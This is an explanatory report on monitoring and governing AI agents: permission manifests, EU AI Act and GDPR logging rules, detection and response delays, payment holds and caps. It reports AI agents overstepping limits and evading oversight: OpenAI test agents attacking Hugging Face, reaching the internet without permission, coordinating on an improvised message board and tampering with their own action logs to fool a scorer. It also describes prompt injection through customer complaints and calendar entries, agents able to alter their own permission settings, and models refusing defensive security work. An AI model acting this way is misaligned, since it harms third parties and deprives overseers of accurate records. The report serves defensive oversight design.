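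The index could help a company decide how often to review each agent as a whole. But the checks on a payment tool should come from that tool's own line in the manifest, and a low index should never switch them off.

### Capability and permission

A manifest mostly states what an agent may do, which can be much less than what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) rates the two separately. It uses "capability" for technical ability alone, rated from C1 to C5, and rates the autonomy an organisation allows from A1 to A5. The capability level sets the highest permission available, so a C3 system can have at most A3. The organisation grants a lower level if the risk is unacceptable, and if even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

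The paper describes two of the company's own systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but it runs under human supervision (A3) because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other data. The second answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could perform tasks at C3 but may only give advice (A2) because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment underground.

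Zheng and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively. They give no incident figures and no comparison with systems without the framework, so the cases show only that reviewers can apply it.

At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other measure that limits the harm. A £40 refund issued without a clerk has no approval and can't be reversed, so the shop would need another measure, such as the ten-minute hold on payments. Without one, the agent would be operating at A4, which is more autonomy than a system rated C3 is allowed.

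The gap between the two ratings also affects what to monitor. A model that can write programs but has no tool to run them poses little danger until someone adds the tool by mistake or the agent finds another way to run code. The shop should therefore look closely at blocked proposals and at any program the agent's process starts. A weaker model with the same manifest might need only the ordinary log.

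### When the manifest stops matching the agent

An MCP server can change the tools it declares at any time. It should notify subscribed clients of a change, but a faulty or hostile server might not. The harness should fetch the list of tools itself and compare a hash of each tool's definition with the hash the shop approved. A new or altered tool stays off until someone has classified it. This comparison can't detect a change in the server's code if the definition stays the same, so the shop also needs records of what the tool did.

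**Combinations.** Willison, the blogger quoted earlier, calls three abilities together the "lethal trifecta": reading private data, taking in text from strangers, and sending messages out. Models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. The Model Context Protocol post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that ran code.

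The refund agent gets all three abilities from ordinary tools. It reads orders, receives complaints and writes letters, so a customer could write a complaint that hides a request for someone else's address. An agent with thirty tools has 4,060 possible sets of three, which is too many to review in advance. Instead, a program can tag each tool with the abilities it provides and check which tags occur together in a task.

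One suggested rule blocks outgoing messages, or requires approval for them, once an agent has read untrusted text. Every task for the refund agent begins with a complaint, which is untrusted text, so the rule would block or require approval for every letter. The refund agent needs the narrower check in line 4, which lets it write to a customer only about her own order.

**Model updates.** A new model may plan further ahead or use a tool in ways the old one never did. This doesn't change the list of tools, so the manifest has to include the model's version. If the provider's reply shows a different version, the harness can require approval for every refund again until the shop has tested the new model. Zheng and colleagues also advise rating the whole system rather than its parts. In their data-repair system, each agent was at C3, but together they reached C4, so adding a second agent is another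 reason to repeat the assessment.

**Shell access.** An agent with a shell can run commands on a computer, so it can delete files or open network connections without calling any declared tool. The manifest has to list everything the agent's account can access on that machine as within reach, and the operating system has to record what the agent does.

An agent with a shell might also change its own limits. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations. Agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because doing so could alter their permission settings. The shop should likewise keep the manifest where the agent can't write to it.

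### Comparing declared and observed behaviour

The simplest check is to compare the tools in the log with those in the manifest. A single call to an undeclared tool is enough for an alarm. If the agent hasn't used a declared tool for three months, the shop can probably remove it and have one less tool to monitor.

This comparison can't detect unusual behaviour with declared tools. For that, MI9 compares recent behaviour with a baseline, a record of what the agent usually does while pursuing the same goal. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the usual shares of each type of event, pᵢ, and the recent shares, qᵢ:

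JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no type of event in common. Suppose the refund agent's tool calls are usually 50% order lookups, 30% letters and 20% refunds, and this week they are 40%, 30% and 30%. The share of refunds has risen by half, but the divergence is only about 0.011. Whether that sets off an alarm depends on how much the shares normally vary, which is why MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation.

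If one call in a thousand went to an undeclared tool, the divergence would be about 0.0005, which would easily go unnoticed, but comparing calls with the manifest would catch the first such call. Neither method would catch the toaster refund, because the agent used the right tools in the usual proportions.

A baseline also includes any fault present from the start. If the agent has refunded the wrong people since its first day, those refunds count as normal. The manifest doesn't have this weakness because people wrote it before the agent ran, though they may have written it badly.

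### The case for strict defaults

A program needs a default for when a declaration is missing. MCP's default is to treat a tool without hints as high-risk. MI9 similarly denies a change of goal that would move an agent to a higher tier, unless a rule allows it. Both err towards caution because underestimating a risk can do much more harm than overestimating it. If the shop wrongly treats an address lookup as a payment tool, it loses some time, and someone will probably complain and get the setting corrected. But nobody may notice that a payment tool has been treated as a lookup until the money has gone.

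If strict defaults mean asking a person every time, a client would ask for approval constantly, because many MCP servers come without hints, and the approvals would soon mean little. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents see these confirmations as friction and prefer a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can damage. Blocking an unclassified tool until someone has classified it is better than asking about each call, because classification takes a few minutes per tool and the clerks see no extra requests.

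### Settings that travel with the data

A setting can also fail because one part of the system has an old copy of it. Thareja and colleagues faced this problem in PegasusAI Studio, where users choose whether the platform may keep their conversations with an agent. The platform always collects metrics, such as token counts and the duration of tool calls, but keeps prompt text and tool call details only if the user has agreed. An introductory tour asks users to choose, with no answer preselected. If the software can't read the setting, it treats the user as not having agreed.

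The agent's software attaches the user's consent choice to every span. The collector that receives the spans removes the text from any span that doesn't carry consent, so a program with an outdated configuration can't leak a conversation just by sending it. But if a user withdrew consent and the agent kept sending the old "yes", the collector would let the text through. Studio therefore restarts the agent software whenever the setting changes.

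Without consent, the platform's traces don't show which commands an agent ran. Studio can accept that gap because every computation an agent submits goes to the scheduler under the user's identity, which leaves a separate record. The shop has a similar record in the payment provider's list of refunds, but its checks also need the order number and the amount, which are details of a tool call. The shop should therefore have the harness always record those two in separate fields, and attach the consent label only to the complaint and the letters.

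## What must be logged by law or standard, and what may not be kept?

Some laws require operators to keep records of what an automated system did, while data-protection law limits what a company may keep about its customers and staff. Suppose the shop also sells to customers in the EU, so that EU law applies to its refund agent.

### When is an agent high-risk?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logs only from high-risk systems, and an agent isn't high-risk just because it acts alone. AI is high-risk if a product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. AI is also high-risk if it is put to a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers or deciding who gets public benefits.

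An agent that refunds kettles fits neither route. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they only do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting applications into folders, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

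The shop would also become the agent's "provider" by changing what the agent is for. "Provider" is the Act's term for the company responsible for a system's design, whereas the shop was previously only a "deployer", a company that uses the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then requires the original provider to help, for instance by providing technical documentation and describing known failures. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so the shop should read the contract before it gives the agent this new job.

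The Omnibus also narrowed the product route, so AI that only serves convenience or efficiency is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. An agent that answers questions about a lift's service history would probably fall outside the class, but one that can release the brakes would not.

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Many papers from before July 2026 give the original date of August 2026, including *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026). That date was correct when the paper was written in March.

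A system put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to systems of its kind is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule doesn't mention model updates. Replacing an agent's language model can change almost everything the agent does, so an operator shouldn't assume that an update is minor. Anyone who relies on this exception should record each model change and why they consider it insignificant.

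### What the Act requires

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, and assign competent people to oversee it |

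Article 12, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires the log to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider track its systems after sale, and supporting the deployer's own monitoring.

Article 12 itself requires only that the system be able to log. The duty to use this function follows from other articles, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must explain how to collect and store the logs. A provider that ships an agent with logging switched off and doesn't say so in the instructions would therefore create compliance problems for both itself and the deployer.

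According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If a loan agent rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September, a bank that deleted the log in July would have met the minimum, but it would find it hard to argue that six months suited a system for deciding on loans. The same article lets other laws, particularly data-protection law, set a different period.

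Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If a bank rents its loan agent, the vendor may hold the logs of model calls while the bank holds those of applications and payments. The Act requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A loan agent's provider could use this agreement to find out exactly which model version produced each reply.

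Article 14 of the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 12, which covers logging, has no such scale, so the Act does not explicitly require fuller logs for more autonomous systems. In practice, stronger oversight usually leads to fuller logs, because overseers who approve fewer actions depend more on the log.

The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A provider can supply a warning, a clear display and a stop button, but the clerk may still approve every refund without reading it.

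### Does the Act require a log of an agent's actions?

Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the Act "does not mandate agentic action logging". This is true of the refund agent and most other agents, because they aren't high-risk. Article 12 also doesn't contain the words "tool call".

The claim is too strong for a high-risk agent. Suppose the loan agent reads an applicant's file, opens a second person's file by mistake, and rejects the application based on the wrong income. Identifying such risks is one of the purposes of logging under Article 12, but nobody could identify this one from a log that contained only the rejection. To reveal such risks, a log has to include the agent's actions and their order. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a harmless database lookup followed by a harmless email can leak confidential data.

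The Act leaves open how much detail this takes. It lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to *Article 12, EU AI Act*, these systems must record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database they searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

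A provider of loan agents gets no such list. It could argue that blocked proposals, reasoning traces or messages between agents aren't relevant events, and the article's wording alone wouldn't settle whether it was right. Chu also makes the narrower claim that no law requires logs good enough to trace a harm back through many tool calls. This claim is better supported, because Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's purpose without specifying how far back the trace must go.

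The oversight duties cover systems that qualify through the product route in Annex I as well as those classified under Annex III, although Chu says they apply only to the Annex III systems. Chu's criticism of Article 14 is fair, however. If an agent carries out a 30-step plan, the article doesn't specify at which steps a person must be able to intervene, or whether irreversible steps need more attention.

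The Omnibus uses the term "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to check. The code doesn't make any agent high-risk or add logging requirements. More detail may come from the European Commission, which has to publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26. It must also publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months left. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for some Annex I products where the product's own safety law protects people equally well.

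### Guidance without legal force

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that could supply some of the missing detail. The standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract made it binding, and following it would not automatically count as compliance with Article 12. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal, give a system a presumption of compliance. If a vendor claims that its agent conforms to ISO/IEC 24970, the shop should ask which draft or edition the vendor used and not treat the claim as proof of legal compliance.

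Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance specifically for agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI says that agents need managed identities as they become more autonomous, so that an organisation can track what each one did and establish who is accountable. The shop would not be following this guidance while its payment agent and the warehouse's returns agent share one payment account.

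Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. By this they mean that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. They divide the work as follows:

- Developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected.
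- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.
- In a system of several agents, whoever runs the coordinating software keeps the records of all of them coherent.

This list is much more specific than Article 12, but it isn't binding. The participants also say that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 clearly supports only the claim about automatic logs. It doesn't mention protection against tampering, so a provider could comply with it without a hash chain.

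The United States has a survey of monitoring problems rather than a list of requirements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST AI 800-4 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* draws on excerpts from 87 papers and on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, collected at three workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and NIST lists the six resulting categories in its *New Report*.

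| Category | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it refund the right order? |
| Operational | Are the refund tool and the log store running? |
| Human factors | Do clerks and customers understand its messages? |
| Security | Is a complaint trying to manipulate it? |
| Compliance | Does the shop keep and delete records as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers get refunds less often? |

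Participants described several gaps also seen with the refund agent, including logs scattered across many machines, too few methods for detecting deceptive behaviour, and human review that can't keep pace with fast launches. They also lacked guidelines they could trust. NIST lists as open questions how often to monitor, whether monitoring should depend on risk, and how monitoring relates to auditing. The last question matters for retention because a record that helps spot faults this week may be useless to an auditor next year.

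The survey records what worried experts and doesn't measure how often each problem causes harm. The workshops also took place almost a year before publication and covered AI systems in general, so anyone planning records for an agent should treat the categories as a checklist for finding omissions. The shop's manager, for example, might notice that all her dashboards fall under the first two rows.

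### Precedents from trading and cars

Older rules on automation are more concrete than the AI Act. EU trading rules, for example, limit how far a firm's clocks may differ from official time. The limit is strictest for high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second, and loosest for trades that people agree by voice.

If a trader closes one deal by phone every five minutes, a clock that is off by a second won't confuse anyone. But if a program sends 1,000 orders a second, the same error can make an order appear to come before a thousand others that it actually followed. Sequence numbers show which order came first within one firm, but an investigator comparing two firms' records has to rely on their clocks.

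The refund agent is much closer to the phone trader. Each refund takes 0.3 seconds, so a one-second clock error could put about three back-to-back refunds in the wrong order. The error matters only when the shop compares its log with the payment provider's list. The shop could accept a moderately accurate clock for now and tighten the requirement if it runs many agents in parallel.

In cars, the duty to keep logs depends on automation rather than speed. UN Regulation 157 requires cars that can stay in their lane without the driver steering to record whether the person or the system was driving, and each handover between them. After a crash, this record can establish which of them was in control, and it takes far less data than a video of the journey.

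A comparable record for the refund agent would list every change to its approval rule. It might show that clerks approved all refunds until 14:00, that the manager then raised the limit for automatic payment to £50, and that an alarm at 16:20 made clerk approval mandatory for all refunds again. With perhaps ten entries a week, the shop could tell whether a person was supposed to check any given refund. The entries contain nothing about customers, so the shop can keep them for years.

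Both precedents depend on a clear legal boundary. Trading law defines high-frequency trading, and a lane-keeping system is either on or off. No such line separates an agent that asks a person about one refund in ten from one that asks about one in a hundred. Lawmakers could still copy the car rule and require a record when control changes, because they wouldn't have to decide how much autonomy is too much.

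### The duty to keep less

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a company may log. A company may collect only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation), may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, and must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. People can ask a company to delete their data, but it may refuse if, for example, another law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. Health information has extra protection, and a company may use it only if one of a limited set of justifications applies.

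The AI Act doesn't override these duties. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union repeated that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, except for two articles with their own rules on personal data. So the operator of a high-risk system can't use Article 12 to justify storing every conversation forever, because it requires logs of relevant events, not of everything a customer wrote.

Better logging can make the conflict worse, because the reasoning traces and rejected plans that the Singapore principle calls for may repeat personal details from the conversation. The same letter might also end up in the complaints system, the trace store, a vendor's dashboard and a developer's test file, and the shop would have to find all four copies when the customer asked for deletion.

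### A complaint that mentions an illness

Suppose a customer writes: "The lid came off my kettle and the water burned my hand. I have epilepsy, so I can't risk this again. Please refund order 5240." She attaches a photo of the kettle and her hand. The agent needs to know the order number and that the kettle is faulty. It doesn't need to know about her epilepsy, but it can't avoid reading about it.

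The shop could divide the record like this. The retention periods are examples, because the real ones depend on national rules about accounts and legal claims.

| Part of the record | What the shop keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Order, amount, reason code "faulty", rule applied, payment reference | All of it, in the audit log | Seven years, with the accounts |
| Customer's letter | One copy in the complaints system, with a reference in the log | One year after the case closes |
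| The burn | A report in a separate product-safety file | Until it is too late to bring a claim |
| The epilepsy | Nothing outside the letter, unless it becomes relevant to a claim | As long as the letter |
| Photo | The part that shows the kettle | As long as the letter |
| Reasoning trace and drafts | A redacted copy for finding faults | 30 days |
| Clerk's approval | Clerk's number, time, and references to what the screen showed | Seven years, with the refund |

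Even a field such as "injury reported: yes" in the audit log would be health information about an identifiable customer, and the shop would keep it for seven years. The code "faulty" justifies the refund just as well.

If the log points to the letter instead of copying it, the shop can delete the letter in one place. The record of the clerk's screen should work the same way. It can store the layout version and references to the items displayed instead of a screenshot, which would keep a copy of the letter.

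Storing a hash of the letter in the log can still reveal what the letter says. If the log contained a hash of the word "epilepsy", anyone could hash a list of 10,000 illnesses in moments and find the match. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the text before hashing it and stores that number with the letter. Once the shop has deleted the letter and the number, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

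**Redaction.** The agent has to read the complaint, and if the software removed the mention of the illness before the model call, it might also remove something important. The software can remove it before writing the trace instead, much as the collector in PegasusAI Studio strips text when a user hasn't consented. Redacting only the complaint isn't enough, because the model may repeat the illness in its reasoning, reply or tool calls. The shop can keep the illness out of refund tool calls by having the tool accept a reason code instead of free text.

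Redaction software also misses some sensitive details. If ten of 200 daily complaints mention health, software that catches 95% of them would miss one every two days, or about 15 a month. The redacted traces therefore still need restricted access and a short retention period.

Once the shop deletes the letter, an investigator can no longer reconstruct what the model read or tell whether a strange sentence in the complaint misled it. She can still use the rest of the log to confirm that the order belonged to the customer and that £40 went to the right card, and to see which rule allowed the payment. That is enough for most disputes about money. While a case is open, the shop should suspend deletion for that case only.

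If this were a high-risk agent, such as one that decides on loans, the operator couldn't delete its logs after 30 days, because the Act requires keeping them for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The operator could still store the applicant's letter outside the log and record which version the agent read, but it would have to keep the letter available for as long as it was needed to understand the log.

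A developer might later want to test a new model on last year's complaints. Testing a model is a different purpose from answering the customer, so the shop should check whether the law allows this use. Made-up complaints would avoid the problem, but they are likely to contain fewer unexpected cases than real ones.

Some checks can't work without the sensitive detail. Suppose the manager suspects that the agent refuses refunds more often to people who mention a disability. She can't investigate this if every such mention has been removed. The 2026 amendments give companies a narrow permission to use health data for detecting bias that could, for instance, lead to unlawful discrimination. The use must be strictly necessary, and made-up or anonymous data must not be enough for the job. The company must also:

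- replace names with codes and limit who can see the data
- document who had access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends

The rule against sharing would probably stop the shop from sending these letters to an outside analytics company. The permission to check for this kind of bias doesn't oblige any company to do so.

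### Records about the clerks

Logs of human oversight are also records about employees. Viewing times, for example, show whether clerks read the refunds they approve, but a manager could also use them to rank clerks by speed, which is a different purpose. Clerks who know about the ranking may start approving refunds faster, which would worsen the check the shop was trying to measure.

Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate workers' performance. If the shop bought one to score its clerks from the approval log, that system could be high-risk even though the refund agent isn't. Article 26 would then require the shop to inform the clerks and their representatives before using it. A simple count of approvals in a spreadsheet probably wouldn't be an AI system, but the GDPR would still apply, and national employment law might add conditions.

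The shop can get most of the benefit with less data about individuals. Twenty planted refunds are too few to compare clerks, so the manager has little reason to keep individual scores and could pool the results for the whole team, then delete the individual ones after a month. The audit log needs to identify who approved each refund, but it can use a number, with the list of names stored separately. When someone looks up a name because of a disputed payment, the system should log the lookup.

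## How far can monitoring keep up with agents that act quickly?

A shop can keep a complete and lawful record of every refund and still lose money faster than anyone can read the record. How many actions an agent completes before someone stops it depends on three quantities:

actions before the stop = r × (d + s)

Here r is the rate of actions, d is the detection delay, and s is the response time, which runs from the alarm until the agent can no longer act.

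Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay two wrong refunds a second. An alarm goes off after 30 seconds, and a clerk needs five more minutes to read it, ask the manager and switch the agent off. By then 2 × (30 + 300) = 660 refunds have gone out, which is £26,400 at £40 each. If the payment gateway lets through only 20 refunds a minute, 110 go out in that time, which is £4,400.

### Which delay to shorten

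Many alarms go off only after a certain number of suspicious actions. If the shop's alarm is set at 60 refunds, it goes off after 30 seconds at two refunds a second and after 20 minutes at three a minute, but the shop has paid 60 refunds in both cases.

A person takes about as long to respond to a fast agent as to a slow one. During a five-minute response, the fast agent issues 600 refunds and the slow one issues 15. An alarm that went off after 30 refunds instead of 60 would prevent 30 of the fast agent's 660 refunds. With the original alarm, a program that stopped the agent five seconds later would prevent 590.

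For each alarm, it helps to record when it reached a phone, when someone opened it, when someone with authority decided what to do, and when the last payment left. If the clerk spent four of the five minutes looking for the manager, the shop should let clerks stop the agent themselves. A monitor that reads the log once a minute can also delay detection by up to a minute, or 120 refunds.

Some jobs finish before anyone can respond. An agent that issues two refunds a second can refund all 400 buyers of a damaged batch of kettles in 200 seconds. A clerk who switches it off after five and a half minutes is too late to stop any of the refunds.

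### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The two earliest entries in this timeline come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

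| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins, by OpenAI's account |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks and ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
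| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal tool at OpenAI raises an alarm about unusual identity-related calls |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, which it dates from 9 to 13 July, and most of them failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. That averages about one action every 25 seconds, though there were probably bursts. This pace gives a monitor plenty of time compared with the refund example, yet OpenAI's monitoring stopped none of the attack.

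OpenAI had trouble with response as well as detection. Two weeks before the attack peaked, staff received an alarm, traced it to the message board and let the evaluation run. In terms of the formula, the detection delay had ended, but no response followed. The danger was probably less obvious in June than it looks now. OpenAI says early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it says so "with the benefit of hindsight".

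The shop should log what people do with alarms as well as the alarms. Each entry should include who dismissed the alarm, on what evidence, and until when. If every dismissal expires after a day, someone has to look again each day the pattern continues. This takes staff time, but a dismissal without an end date can allow the pattern to continue indefinitely, even if nobody intended that.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Two days at the average rate is about 7,000 actions. Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that plans to use a model in an emergency should test beforehand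 whether the model will do the work.

METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents had also run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions in order to fool the program that scored their test. Altered logs can also mislead a monitor, so a company that measures its detection delay with harmless test faults may underestimate the delay for an agent that hides its actions.

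In the second incident, in March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, Srikumar and Nguyen write. The agent's speed hardly matters here, because one action is enough to expose the data, and the harm then grows with every person or program that opens it. If the shop's agent put a customer list at a public address and strangers opened it every ten seconds, it would be viewed 720 times in two hours. Switching off the agent wouldn't prevent any of those views. The shop would have to close access to the list, and it would need the web server's log to know whom to warn.

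### Checks before and after the action

A synchronous check catches the errors it recognises before the action runs, but it makes every action wait, including the correct ones. If each check takes 200 milliseconds and the agent performs 1,000 actions one after another, the checks add 200 seconds.

How much that delay matters depends on how long the rest of the job takes. If a three-second model call precedes each action, the job takes 50 minutes anyway, and 200 seconds add less than 7%. If a program pays 1,000 refunds from a list at 0.3 seconds each, the job grows from 300 seconds to 500, though a customer waiting for one refund wouldn't notice the extra 0.2 seconds. The checks slow fast loops the most proportionally, and a late response also does the most damage there.

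Published response times can mislead because the clock may start after the action. Pathak and Jain's system, which compares telemetry with written rules, intervened after a median of 127 milliseconds, and within 192 milliseconds 99% of the time. They tested it on five agents that processed customers' orders, using 25 rules and a cluster of three machines. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, with 25 planted violations. They measured the time from the end of the step that broke the rule, so if that step is a refund, the money has left by the time the system intervenes. The system can still stop the next step, such as when one agent has passed on personal data and a second agent is about to send it abroad.

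The shop could make this check synchronous by having the harness report the proposed refund and wait for the verdict before paying. It should then measure the delay itself, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For the same number of agents, a table on scaling gives a median of 62 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 127. For 50 simulated agents, the table gives a 99th percentile of 224 milliseconds, but the text gives a figure below 200.

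Pathak and Jain also tested a central gateway that checked each request synchronously. It took 340 milliseconds and prevented 89.4% of violations, against 98.3% for their own system. The gateway had no access to the record of how data had passed between agents, so this difference doesn't show that asynchronous checking is safer. A dashboard without automatic blocking took 15.2 seconds to show a violation. At two refunds a second, an agent would issue 30 refunds before anyone started to respond. The paper reports that the dashboard prevented 27.1% of violations, which is hard to explain because it couldn't block anything.

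Splitting a synchronous check into two stages can reduce both computation and delay. A light check reads everything, and a heavier one runs only on the small share that the first flags. Anthropic used this approach to reduce the computing overhead of the classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. If a light check takes 20 milliseconds and sends 2% of refunds to a model that needs another 500 milliseconds, the average wait is 30 milliseconds. However, the heavier check never receives what the light one misses. If each recognises 90% of the wrong refunds it receives, and their errors are unrelated, the two together stop 81%.

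An asynchronous check can take longer and consider a whole session, so it is better suited to patterns that no single action reveals. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that companies need more than records for later analysis, and proposes a software layer that changes what an agent does while it runs. The paper has no measurements, and intervening while the agent runs is too loose a standard for payments, because a program could interrupt the refund agent after the payment but before the letter to the customer, too late to save any money.

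An MI9 rule from Wang and colleagues has the same problem. It reports a bank transfer if no manager approves it within 60 seconds, so an agent making two transfers a second can make 120 before the rule reports the first one.

When transfers come quickly, one approval might also clear several pending transfers unless the rule compares transfer numbers, because MI9 keeps the state of a rule for each agent, not for each transfer. MI9 also has a better guard, which requires approval before a transfer. An unapproved proposal then lapses after the 60 seconds. If the manager is late, the customer waits longer, but no money leaves without approval.

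### Holds, caps and stages

The shop can also give its monitors more time by delaying or slowing the effects of the agent's actions. The table applies several such measures to the fault described at the beginning, in which the agent issues two wrong refunds a second and an alarm goes off after 30 seconds.

| Measure | Wrong refunds paid | Cost on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk stops the agent after five minutes | 660 | Someone has to be on call |
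| Cap of 20 refunds a minute | 110 | Customers wait when demand is high |
| Program stops the agent five seconds after the alarm | 70 | A false alarm halts refunds |
| Cap and automatic stop together | About 12 | Both of these costs |
| Ten-minute hold on every payment | 0 | Every customer waits ten minutes |

A hold changes the formula to r × (d + s − h), where h is the length of the hold, and the loss is zero if h is longer than the two delays combined. With a hold, an asynchronous check is as good as a synchronous one for any error it finds in time, provided that the stop also freezes the waiting payments. But the hold has to be long enough for the slowest response, not just the usual one. If the clerk is at lunch and takes 15 minutes to respond, the first five and a half minutes' worth of payments go out before the stop, and the loss is again 660.

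Holding every action would be a mistake, because some, such as blocking a stolen card or closing a data leak, do more good the sooner they happen. The hold should apply to the refund tool and perhaps to letters, since neither refunds nor letters can be taken back.

Enforcing a cap doesn't require judging whether a refund is right, so a cap also limits errors that no rule describes. But if the counter resets at the start of each minute, the agent can pay 20 refunds in the last ten seconds of one minute and 20 more in the first ten seconds of the next. In the example, up to 140 refunds then get through instead of 110. Spacing the payments three seconds apart avoids this.

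A cap can also slow down the alarm. If the alarm goes off only after 60 completed refunds, the agent takes three minutes to reach that number under the cap, and another 100 refunds go out during the response, for a total of 160. The alarm should count proposals, including those the cap is holding back, since they still arrive at two a second. Counting attempts would also have suited the Hugging Face attack, because most of the actions failed and a limit on successful ones would not have counted those failures.

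A limit per minute also doesn't cap the total. Over a weekend without staff, 20 refunds a minute add up to 57,600 refunds, or £2.3 million. The shop also needs a daily limit on the amount refunded, and it should put both limits where the agent can't change them, such as in the gateway or the payment account. If a genuine recall requires 400 refunds, they will take 20 minutes under the per-minute limit, which is an acceptable wait for customers. If the manager raises that limit for a busy day, the log should record who raised it and when it returns to normal.

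Staged execution separates preparing a change from putting it into effect. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that redesign machine parts. In its main example, an agent widens the cooling channels of a battery plate, and software simulates the new design's temperature and pressure. The design remains a candidate until it passes a separate check and enters the official version, which other departments use to order and build parts.

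The check keeps one list of rules the change is known to break and another of facts nobody has established yet. If the first list has any entries, the change fails. If only the second does, the change waits, whereas a system that looks only for violations would let it through. The change can pass only when both lists are empty and the evidence the check requires is complete. In tests, the framework admitted none of 29 hazardous changes. According to the paper, this result confirms that the software follows its specification on a fixed set of cases and isn't an estimate of safety.

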